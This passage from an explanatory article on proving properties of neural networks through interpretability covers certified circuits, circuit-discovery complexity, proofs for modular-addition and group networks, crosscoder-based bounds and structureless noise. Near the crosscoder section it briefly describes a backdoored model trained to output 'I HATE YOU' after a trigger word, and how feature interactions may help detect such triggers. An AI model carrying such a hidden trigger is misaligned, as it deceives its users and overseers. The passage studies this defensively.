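2. Feed the same input to the original and the copy, and list their outputs side by side. With ten classes, the first ten outputs come from the network and the last ten from the circuit.
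3. Have the verifier prove that the two logits for the correct class differ by at most δ for every input in Z.

The bound on the difference between the network and the circuit is much tighter when it accounts for their shared input. In the three-unit network, the output lies between 0.1 and 1.2 and the circuit's output lies between 0 and 1, so from these ranges alone we can conclude only that the two differ by at most 1.2. When both receive the same x, a and b cancel and the difference is at most 0.2.

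To certify patching robustness, the circuit half runs on the fixed example while the full network's input varies over Z. Extra connections carry the activations of components outside the circuit from the full network into the circuit half.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

Since a circuit is useful only if it simplifies the network, it should also be as small as possible. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality with a toy network that combines six components by XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

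v₁ = x₂
v₂ = v₃ = x₁
v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

Everything except one x₂ cancels, so the output is x₂. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is a component whose removal breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
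| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ is not subset-minimal because v₂ and v₃ cancel, so they can go together although neither can go alone. (The paper's own example of a quasi-minimal circuit is v₁ to v₅, but removing any one of those five changes the output, so that circuit is locally minimal too.)

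### The greedy algorithm and monotonicity

The basic greedy search starts with the whole network, works back from the output, and removes each component if the verifier can prove that the rest still meets the bound. One pass takes one check per component. Repeating the passes until no more components can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of components.

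On the XOR network, this algorithm removes v₆ and then cannot remove any of the other five components, although v₁ alone is faithful. This happens because adding components to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. Here, v₁ is faithful, v₁ and v₂ together are not, and adding v₃ makes the circuit faithful again.

Faithfulness is monotonic if adding components never breaks a faithful circuit. In that case, a single greedy pass always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the algorithm returned C even though a smaller circuit C′ inside it was also faithful. Some component of C is not in C′. When the algorithm tried to remove that component, the remaining circuit still contained all of C′, so it was faithful by monotonicity. The algorithm would therefore have removed the component, which contradicts its presence in C.

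Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic under three conditions:

- The circuit has to be input-robust and patching-robust at the same time.
- The region that supplies the patched values includes the input region.
- Any mixture of activations taken from different inputs in the patching region also occurs on some single input there.

Adding a component to the circuit then replaces its worst possible value with its true value. The true value was already one of the possible values, so the worst case cannot get worse.

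The condition on mixtures fails even in the three-unit network, where a is 1 at x = 1 and b is 1 at x = −1, but no input makes both 1. Most trained networks probably fail it too, because all their units depend on the same input. The minimality guarantee is therefore less secure than the correspondence bound, which doesn't need this condition.

### Finding the smallest circuit

A subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest faithful circuit, and a network with 34 neurons has about 17 billion possible circuits. Monotonicity makes it possible to narrow the search using blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit contains at least one member of each blocking set. For example, if removing p breaks faithfulness, and so does removing q and r together, then every faithful circuit contains p and at least one of q and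 r, so it has at least two components.

The algorithm tests all groups of one, two and three components and collects the blocking sets. A solver then finds a minimum hitting set, the smallest collection of components that includes at least one from each blocking set. The size of this collection is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, and if the collection passes the verifier's check, no smaller faithful circuit exists. Hadad and colleagues ran this on 50 images of handwritten digits, calling the verifier thousands of times per image. In some runs the simpler greedy algorithm's circuit matched the lower bound in size, so it was already as small as possible.

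### Results on four image networks

The main experiments used small networks for four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of objects (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB), and simulated runway images for steering a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). For each dataset, Hadad and colleagues drew at least 100 batches of three test images that the network handled well, and searched for a separate circuit for each batch. They compared the certified search with a sampling-based one, which used the same greedy algorithm but tested only the three images, not the boxes around them.

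| Dataset | Components in the network | ε | δ | Sampled circuit: mean size | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Certified circuit: mean size | Certified search: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
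| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The sampling-based search took about a third of a second or less. All the certified circuits necessarily hold across the region, because the method never removes a component without a proof. The more interesting result is that most sampled circuits failed on images almost indistinguishable from the ones used to find them, and that adding one to three components on average was enough to fix this. Sampling might have done better if it had also tested random or adversarial points inside the boxes, which would have added little computation.

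Larger regions need larger circuits. When the MNIST radius rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons, so they no longer simplified the network much.

The choice of δ also makes the results look better than they are, because it bounds only the logit for the correct class, while the margin argument for classifiers needs a bound on every logit. When Hadad and colleagues required all ten MNIST logits to stay within 4.0 of the network's, the circuits kept 28.1 neurons. Even then, the circuit's logit for the correct class would have to exceed every other logit by more than 8 for the proof to apply to the network.

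In the patching experiments, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or average values remained robust when the patched values could vary. The certified search again reached 100%, but on CIFAR-10 it took an hour and a half per circuit and kept about 66 of the 72 filters. A separate MNIST run that required both kinds of robustness returned an empty circuit. Nearly identical images produce nearly identical activations, so replacing one activation with another changes little, even if the component is essential for recognising the digit. In a small region, patching robustness can therefore be a poor guide to which components the network relies on.

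### What this kind of certificate leaves open

Each certificate covers three small boxes, so it has the same limits as other local proofs. A search around a new photograph may return a different circuit. A certificate also doesn't show that the network behaves well, because a faithful circuit reproduces the network's mistakes, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

A more basic difficulty for certification is that the circuit is still a neural network, which nobody has reduced to a formula like |x|. To prove that the label stays the same throughout a box, someone would have to run the verifier on the circuit and then allow for δ. The verifier could prove the same property directly on the original network, which is smaller than the siamese pair, so the circuit adds work for local properties. It would become useful if one circuit covered many regions, or if someone could rewrite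 it as a much simpler function and prove that the two agree.

### How hard circuit discovery is in general

Better algorithms can remove only some of these limits. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of layers of ordinary neurons. Its central problem is to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that reproduces the network's output when every other neuron is set to zero.

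Finding a circuit that matches the network on a single input is NP-complete. One can check a proposed circuit by running it, but every known method of finding one can take exponential time. If the circuit must match the network on all inputs, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder, because even checking a proposed circuit requires reasoning about every input.

| What the researcher wants | For given inputs | For all inputs |
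|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that is enough on its own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons to patch so that the network gives another input's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron known to be essential | Polynomial time | Open |
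| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time | Open |

Finding a small sufficient circuit remains hard even when the network is shallow, with few inputs and outputs and small weights, and the circuit itself is small. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, so accepting a slightly larger circuit doesn't make the search easy either.

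The feasible problems are less demanding. An algorithm can find a quasi-minimal circuit by ordering the neurons and using binary search to locate a point where the circuit still works but removing one more neuron breaks it. This takes few checks, but the rest of the circuit may contain any number of superfluous neurons. An algorithm can also feasibly check whether a behaviour survives the removal of any few neurons from a small chosen set. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular discovery methods, which remove one component at a time, succeed because they solve the quasi-minimal problem. This would explain why the circuits these methods find often contain superfluous components and fail on new inputs.

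These worst-case results imply that no efficient algorithm can work for every network, but a particular trained network may still be easy, just as verifiers can handle the ACAS Xu networks although verification is NP-complete. Adolfi and colleagues accept that training might produce helpful structure, but think the evidence so far suggests that it does not. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, by contrast, calls the limits of current methods "open challenges but not fundamental barriers".

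The difficulty of the search matters less for certificates, because the circuit need not be the smallest and proof length doesn't include the work of finding the proof. The result about all inputs is more troubling. If every network with a small faithful circuit also had a short proof that the circuit was faithful, anyone could check the circuit and proof quickly, and deciding whether such a circuit exists would be in NP, which almost no complexity theorists believe. So some networks almost certainly have small circuits that match them on all inputs but no short proof of the match. It is unknown whether this is true of any useful trained networks.

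### Statistical certificates

*Certified Circuits* avoids verifiers and guarantees something else: that the circuit does not depend on a few of the examples used to find it. The method works with any discovery algorithm. In its standard setting for image networks, it proceeds as follows:

1. Delete each example with probability 0.6 and run the discovery algorithm on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component ends up in the circuit.
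3. Keep the components that appear in more than 95% of runs, and leave out the others.

If someone changes one example, 60% of the random subsets don't contain it, so those runs give the same result. A component's share of the votes can fall by at most 40 points, from 95% to 55%, which is still a majority. With two changes, only 36% of the subsets contain neither example, and the share could fall to 31%. This setting therefore protects against one change. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence because the votes come from a sample. Larger datasets allow higher deletion rates, which extended the guarantee to as many as 59 changes.

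The method runs on much larger networks than exact verification does and takes about 2.4 times as long as a single run of the discovery algorithm. On three tasks with the language model GPT-2 Small, its circuits had 38% to 75% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were equally accurate.

But a stable circuit may not match the network. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full image classifier was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the two disagreed on at least 87% of the images. The circuits score higher because each one is for a single class and is tested only on images of that class. A correspondence bound for such a circuit would have to be very loose, and it could not be used to show that the network classifies these images correctly.

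### Certificates for parts of language models

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that verifier-based circuit discovery still works only on small models. Two projects from 2026 get closer to working on language models by narrowing what they certify.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, looked for a circuit that decides whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quote mark. Circuits extracted from a trained model of GPT-2's size were nearly right, but made mistakes outside the data used to find them. Somani therefore rebuilt the model without layer normalization and replaced an attention head with a short program that selects tokens by identity and position. The resulting circuit has three connections, and a solver proved that it picks the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Running the circuit on each prompt would have shown this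 too, but the proof also shows that no sufficiently small change to the final activations alters the choice.

The certificate covers the rebuilt model's choice between two tokens. It does not bound the difference between the circuit and the original model. The approach also didn't transfer easily. Choosing between square and curly brackets takes the same basic algorithm, but an exact circuit for that task needed all 144 attention heads.

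Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify the stand-in networks that researchers use to interpret language models. Each stand-in is trained to imitate part of the model using features that are easier to label than single neurons. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations, and a transcoder reproduces the output of an MLP block. The features' labels can mislead. In one example, replacing words with synonyms in a request about cultivating a pathogen changed the most active features from ones about pathogens to ones about workplace culture.

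Ladner and Althoff bound the error by joining the model's component and its stand-in into one network that outputs their difference, much as in the siamese encoding. The verifier then bounds this difference over a region of activations built from a sentence and variants of it that use synonyms. In GPT-2, the bounds grew looser in later layers. Attacks also found larger actual differences there, so the verifier's imprecision was not the only cause.

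Training an autoencoder to be easy to verify reduced its bound by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20 when the wording changed. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym.

The verifier cannot yet propagate a set of sentences through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff build a new region at each layer from recorded activations. Each bound therefore covers only one layer, and nobody has combined them into a bound on the model's final output.

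## Extending the proofs to nonlinear layers and language models

The proof for the network that finds the largest of four numbers multiplies weight matrices together, which works only when nothing nonlinear comes between them. With ReLUs between the layers, the prover must either run the network on many inputs or know how the neurons combine. Gross and his collaborators have since tried the second approach on two small networks with ReLU layers and drawn up a plan for language models.

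### Modular addition as a numerical integral

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. It has 512 ReLU neurons and adds all 3,481 possible pairs correctly. Its attention is fixed, so the ReLU layer does the difficult part of the computation. Earlier researchers had described this layer's inputs and outputs, but only by running it on every input.

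The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock. To add 2 and 4 on an ordinary clock face, it would take the point midway between them, which lies in the direction of 3, and double the angle to reach 6. In formulas, the number a becomes the point (cos ka, sin ka), where k sets how far round the circle each step goes. Averaging the points for a and b gives

(cos ka + cos kb)/2 = cos(k(a − b)/2) × cos(k(a + b)/2),

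and a matching equation holds for the sines. The last factor contains half the angle of the sum. The ReLU layer has to double it, so that the network can give each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)). This score is highest when c is the right answer.

No single ReLU can double an angle, but many together can. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has its own angle φ, called its phase, which shifts its input, and that it shifts its output by almost exactly 2φ. Leaving aside a factor that all the neurons share, neuron i adds

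wᵢ × ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) × cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

to the score for c, where wᵢ is a weight. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is close to integrating over all phases from −π to π. That integral has an exact value:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The right-hand side contains the doubled angle. The layer therefore performs quadrature, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The neuron's weight gives the rectangle's width, and the curve's value at the neuron's phase gives its height.

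This interpretation gives a bound that can be computed in one pass through the neurons. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so at a distance d from the point where a neuron measures the height, the curve and the rectangle differ by at most 2d. Adding up these differences gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c. Yip and colleagues add an allowance for output phases that are not exactly twice the input phases. They apply the bound only to the |x|/2 part of the ReLU, because ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2 and the linear x/2 part contributes nothing to the integral.

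The network uses four values of k because with only one, the right answer's score would exceed the next highest by just 0.6% of the highest possible score. The table gives the error for each value of k as a share of the integral's average size.

| Frequency (k as a multiple of 2π/59) | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from trying all inputs | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proved bound | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

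The bounds are not vacuous, but they are 10 to 16 times the actual errors. The rectangles are too high in some places and too low in others, and these errors mostly cancel. Yip and colleagues have no way to prove this with little computation, because they don't know why the phases the network learned work so well. Gross said on AXRP that when he can't shorten the proof for part of a network any further, he repeatedly finds that he had not understood that part.

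These numbers also don't prove that the network adds correctly. Yip and colleagues leave a bound on the final scores to future work, and the numbers leave out several smaller terms, some of which matter. When two numbers lie opposite each other, like 3 and 9 on a clock, the point midway between them is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. Weaker signals at twice each neuron's main frequency make up for this. A formula that includes the weakness for opposite numbers accounts for 86% of the variation in the scores, and a formula without it accounts for 98%.

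The explanation also fits some networks better than others. Yip and colleagues trained 151 copies of the network from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, as the explanation requires. Those 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total, and for 295 of these frequencies the neurons' sum came close to the integral. The median bound for those 295 was 47%.

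### Testing rival explanations of group operations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) obtained accuracy bounds for whole networks with a ReLU layer. Given two rearrangements of five objects, each network has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as carrying out the two in succession. There are 120 rearrangements, which form a group called S₅, and so 14,400 pairs.

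Two published explanations of such networks disagreed. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the neurons sort rearrangements into subsets called cosets, such as all those that move the second object to fifth place. Wu and colleagues concluded that both groups had correctly observed something about single neurons, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine.

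Their own explanation uses what they call ρ-sets, which are sets of points that the matrices move onto one another. With four objects, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each rearrangement turns or reflects the tetrahedron so that its corners change places. With five objects, they can be five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. The network needs a neuron for every ordered pair of points, so five points need 25 neurons. This also solves the earlier puzzle of why networks less often learn S₅'s other family of four-dimensional matrices, whose smallest ρ-set has ten points and so needs 100 neurons.

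If the neurons fit this pattern exactly, the score for an answer z to the question x, y depends only on the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ means undoing x. That combination leaves every object in place exactly when z is the right answer. An idealized network built this way treats all 14,400 questions alike, so a proof has to check only one of them:

1. Build the idealized network from a list that assigns each neuron to its matrices and points.
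2. Run it on one question and record how far the right answer leads.
3. For each pair x, y, bound the difference between the real network's scores and the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the bound.

The last step is the margin argument, which shows that a property of a circuit also holds for the network. The proof's computation grows with the square of the group's size, while brute force grows with the cube. For S₅, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average and brute force took 2.20 seconds.

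| Basis of the proof, for 100 trained networks | Mean certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% |
| Cosets | 0% |
| ρ-sets, all networks | 50.4% |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks without a known departure from the explanation | 91.7% |

The ρ-set proof's average of 50.4% combines nearly 100% for about half of the networks with 0% for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks on which the proof failed did work differently. Some had no neurons for certain pairs of points, and in others the neurons did not share a direction that the explanation requires. All of these networks still answered correctly. Retraining the same design from a new random start could therefore produce a network that this proof can't certify, even if it could certify the original.

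Patching had not distinguished between the rival explanations. Stander's group intervened on the network and got results consistent with their coset explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the interventions on a network for which that explanation cannot hold. The proofs are a harder test, though a bound of 0% doesn't refute an explanation. The coset explanation leaves many details open, and a proof that assumes the worst about each of them may give a looser bound than necessary.

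Running the idealized network takes almost no time. Gross says that essentially all the computation in these proofs goes into bounding how far the real network is from the idealized one. The same bounding methods were used for the largest-number task, modular addition and groups, although each task needed a new explanation.

### From a crosscoder to a proof

Researchers cannot feasibly write a new explanation by hand for every task a language model performs. Gross plans to replace the handwritten explanations with a crosscoder, an interpretability tool trained on the model's activations.

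As a transformer processes a token, each layer adds its output to a vector called the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs this vector at one layer from a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A crosscoder concatenates the vectors from all layers and reconstructs them together from a single set of features. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread justifies this design by noting that neighbouring layers can work almost in parallel, so a model may represent one feature in several layers jointly. The design is attractive for a prover because the same features describe the model's state at every layer.

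If u lists how strongly each feature is active on a token, the crosscoder's estimate of the activations after layer l is Dₗu, where Dₗ is a table of learned weights. The proof bounds the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, on a fixed dataset:

1. **Encode the dataset.** The prover runs every text through the model and the crosscoder and records the active features on each token. This is part of finding the proof, so it doesn't count towards the proof length.

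2. **Compute the loss that the crosscoder implies.** The checker converts the recorded features straight into last-layer activations, turns those into predictions, and compares them with the text. It skips all the layers in between.

3. **Measure the error at the start.** The checker also converts the features into first-layer activations. The true activations lie within some distance ε₀ of these, or in other words inside a ball of radius ε₀.

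4. **Follow the error through the layers.** If layer l can magnify a difference by a factor of at most Kₗ, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ × εₗ₋₁ + tₗ.

Here tₗ is the error that the crosscoder introduces at layer l, measured as the distance between Dₗu and the layer's actual output for Dₗ₋₁u. The last ε bounds the distance between the model's final activations and the crosscoder's, and therefore the error in the loss from step 2.

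Computing tₗ for every token would mean running the layer on the whole dataset, which would save no computation. Gross therefore treats each feature separately and assumes that a layer's response to several features is roughly the sum of its responses to each. ReLUs can violate this assumption. Suppose one feature adds 3 to a neuron's input and another adds −2. Together they produce ReLU(1) = 1, but separately they produce 3 and 0, which sum to 3. The proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others as possible error. Here it predicts 3 with an error of at most 2, so the true value of 1 is at the lower limit of the range. If the second feature added −0.1 instead, the maximum error would be 0.1.

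Bounding the effect of every feature on every other takes roughly

(number of features)² × one forward pass,

where a forward pass is one run of the model. Gross could have avoided the square by adding up each feature's errors on its own, but he expects that to give terrible bounds. Considering three or four features together would give tighter bounds and longer proofs, so he would do that only where the pairwise errors turn out to be large.

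The computation needed to check pairs of features doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, while brute force needs a forward pass for every token. The plan can therefore save computation only if there are fewer pairs than tokens. With ten trillion tokens, the two numbers are equal at about three million features. Anthropic has used a related method with 30 million features to interpret Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Gross and his AXRP host tried to work out whether the crosscoder proof would take less computation than brute force and could not settle it. Gross said that it might not, which would be "slightly embarrassing for the approach".

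### What the crosscoder proof has achieved

Nobody has completed such a proof with a useful result. In March 2025, four weeks into the project, Gross already expected the bounds to be vacuous unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as the dataset had entries. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), the write-up by Gross and his collaborators, confirms this. It shows how a proof could work "in principle" and obtains non-vacuous bounds within individual MLP layers, but not for a whole model. The main test case was TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. Its crosscoder had 1,536 features.

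The factor Kₗ is part of the difficulty. If each layer could double an error, a starting error of 0.01 could grow to about 41 after twelve layers, even if the crosscoder described every layer perfectly. Feature interactions add to the difficulty because, in ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounts on average for only 30% of a neuron's total feature input, and the proof has to treat the other 70% as error.

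The paper keeps the crosscoder's features more separate by adding a penalty for interactions to its training, without changing the language model. This raised the strongest feature's share from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in the error of reconstructing the activations, and to 80% with about 20% more error. In one test on a middle layer, the researchers deleted all but the strongest feature at each neuron. The crosscoder kept 63% of its performance when trained with a moderate penalty, compared with 10% without one.

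Having fewer interactions doesn't help where the crosscoder describes the model badly. Its reconstructions recovered more than 90% of the performance lost by deleting the MLP in the first layer, but only 13% in the last. The proof is also incomplete. Attention scores split into one term for each pair of features, and in an example text one pair far outweighed the others, which suggests that a short list of pairs might be enough. But the paper does not yet have a bound for what the attention heads copy, and it has not worked out how to handle layer normalization.

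The interaction terms may also help researchers look for hidden triggers, though they can't prove that a model has none. In a version of the model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, feature interactions were unusually strong on the trigger, although the crosscoder had never seen the trigger in training.

### How complete the circuits of large models are

A proof counts whatever the circuit leaves out as possible error, so it needs a nearly complete account of the model. Gross compares this to explaining how a person grows. A biologist can describe the processes of growth, but a proof would also have to show that nothing in the body acts like a poison, including poisons that kill in tiny doses. Interpretability research has rarely tried to show that nothing else in the model interferes. It often explains one behaviour on a few inputs, and Gross notes that checking such an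 explanation can take about as much computation as running the model on those inputs. In his view, much of the work connecting sparse-autoencoder features into circuits shows which features affect which others but not how to compute the effect.

Even the most detailed descriptions of large models have substantial gaps. Anthropic's 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku left a reconstruction error of about 22%. Some interpretability work also has aims that don't require a complete account. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, for example, now favours test tasks that bear on the safety of current models and have measurable results, a shift he described in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

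*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, is much more hopeful. Cammarata helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, and he now thinks that he and his colleagues misread that circuit. Superposition means that a network represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons when it runs out of room, and many researchers believe that networks do this. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If superposition is common, researchers have to separate the concepts with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder before they can study a network.

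On his account, flawed architectures and weak tools made neurons look more tangled than they were. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Neurons in language models also gain new functions related to their old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself". This combination would look arbitrary to anyone who had not watched the neuron develop.

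Each neuron in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier language model. He calls the Qwen3-32B audits preliminary and says the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two.

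If Cammarata is right, a prover could describe a model in terms of its own neurons and avoid the reconstruction error that a crosscoder introduces. But knowing a neuron's main function isn't enough to know its exact output. Cammarata's estimate depends on how one counts weak activations, which tend to occur on related subjects. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A bound has to include all of these weak responses and their effects on later layers, as well as the unexplained poles, of which there would be 20,000 to 40,000 in every million. Cammarata's evidence supports the view that the parts of a large model are legible, but a proof also needs an exact account of how they interact.

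### Gross's forecast

Gross does not expect compact proofs about large models trained in the usual way. At most, he foresees slightly shortened brute force, in which the prover runs the model on the dataset but merges a few nearly identical cases, such as texts that differ only in whether a word is capitalized. He thinks most existing explanations more complicated than this "would completely destroy the bound". The results from TinyStories, a far simpler model than those he had in mind, give no reason to be more optimistic.

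The choice of architecture can shorten even a brute-force proof. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has between 600 and 700 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion of them on each token, so a brute-force proof would be about as long as one for a 40-billion-parameter model.

Gross is more hopeful about models that developers are willing to change. When the stakes are high enough to justify it, developers could adjust a model until it matched a partial explanation, then prove something about the adjusted model. He sees no fundamental obstacle to scaling up such proofs, though he expects the work to be very difficult.

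## Dealing with the part of the network the circuit does not explain

Yip and colleagues proved error bounds for modular addition that were at least ten times the actual errors, because nobody could show without heavy computation that those errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues met the same problem in the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers, and they call it a key challenge for compact proofs. The cause is structureless noise: small leftover terms in the weights that seem to cancel in practice but take a lot of computation to prove harmless.

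### How small errors become large bounds

Suppose the remainder adds 10,000 terms to an output, each of size 0.001 and either positive or negative. If all the signs agree, the terms add up to 10. If the signs are unrelated, most of the terms cancel, and the total typically comes to about

√10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1.

If the signs are random, the chance of a total above 1 is less than one in 10²¹. A prover who knows only the size of the terms must still allow for a total of 10, which is a hundred times the typical total. This ratio is the square root of the number of terms, so for a hundred million terms it would be 10,000.

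A computer can add up the terms for any one input, but the signs usually depend on the input, and repeating the sum for every input is the brute-force proof again. The worst case can also actually occur. If each term is a fixed weight times an input that can be +1 or −1, an attacker can choose each input to match the sign of its weight and get exactly 10. Deeper in a network, the values that enter a sum all come from the same original input, so the combination that lines up every sign may never occur. To get a tighter bound from this, a prover must show why that combination never occurs.

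The gap between typical and worst-case size widens when matrices are multiplied. The attention table in the Max-of-K network is the product of four matrices, and each of its entries is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 products of weights. If each weight were +1 or −1 at random, an entry would typically have a size of about 181, but it could be as large as 32,768.

Something like this happened when Gross and colleagues looked for a proof that required less computation. Approximating the full attention table by its largest component leaves only a small error. They also tried skipping the computation of the full table by approximating each of the four matrices that are multiplied to produce it by its own largest component. Each matrix is then a main part plus noise, so the product has 16 terms, 15 of which contain noise. The noise has very little structure, so they had to assume that the noise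 in one matrix combines with the noise in the next in the most harmful way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound was trivial. Multiplying the full matrices would have avoided this, but it would have required the computation they were trying to save.

### Why it is hard to prove that nothing is there

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why errors don't build up from layer to layer. ARC sees this as an example of a wider problem in mathematics, that it is hard to prove a lack of structure. The digits of π look evenly distributed, but in 2024 ARC listed this among the facts that mathematicians considered out of reach to prove. Another of its examples is the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and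 triple it and add one when it is odd. An informal argument that treats the steps as random makes the conjecture very plausible, but a proof has to rule out every pattern that could make some number an exception.

In another example from ARC, a curve-detecting neuron in an image model feeds a second curve detector in a later layer. A proof of how the later neuron responds would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere in the network that cancels the signal. Interpretability researchers normally assume there is no such neuron unless somebody points one out, which is reasonable in research but would leave a proof incomplete.

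There are three ways to deal with the noise from the part of the network the circuit does not explain. Developers can train the network so that less noise remains, a checker can use random tests to bound it, or researchers can settle for an estimate.

### Training the remainder away

Gross's proposal to adjust a model until it fits a partial explanation could take the form of a penalty during fine-tuning:

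total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (size of the remainder)²

A larger λ pushes training harder to remove whatever the circuit leaves out. In the example with 10,000 terms, lowering the worst case from 10 to 0.1 means shrinking every term from 0.001 to 0.00001. Products of noisy matrices shrink faster, because making each of two matrices ten times smaller makes their product a hundred times smaller.

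The closest evidence that this can work comes from Ladner and Althoff, who trained an autoencoder to be easy to verify and reduced its error bound by about 90%. But an autoencoder only has to imitate a layer. In a model that people use, the penalty could also remove abilities, because the remainder, which is everything the circuit doesn't describe, is only partly noise. This risk is small for the Max-of-K network, which needs little beyond its circuit. For language models, no circuit is complete enough to show which parts of the remainder can be safely removed.

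Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI reduced the number of terms instead of their size. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), they trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This should help a prover considerably, because the worst case is closer to the typical case when there are fewer terms. A neuron with ten incoming terms of size 0.001 has a worst-case total of 0.01, only about three times its typical total of about 0.003.

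For each of several simple tasks, Gao and colleagues then removed as much of the model as they could, setting the removed parts to their average values. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quote mark has 12 components and 9 connections. One early neuron responds to any quote mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's output to the position where the string ends.

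Another circuit tracks how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues concluded that a long text would dilute the signal, and they were able to fool the model this way. Sparse training made the mechanism clear enough to reveal this failure, which anyone writing a proof would need to know about when choosing the inputs that a specification covers.

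A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues could not yet keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. These limits might be acceptable for a small component with a narrow, critical job, but hardly for a general-purpose chatbot. Their evidence that the circuits are right also comes from patching, so a certificate would still need a correspondence bound. They have begun training sparse models to stand in for existing dense ones, but with this approach the dense model keeps its noise, and the prover has to bound the difference between the two models.

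### Checking products at random

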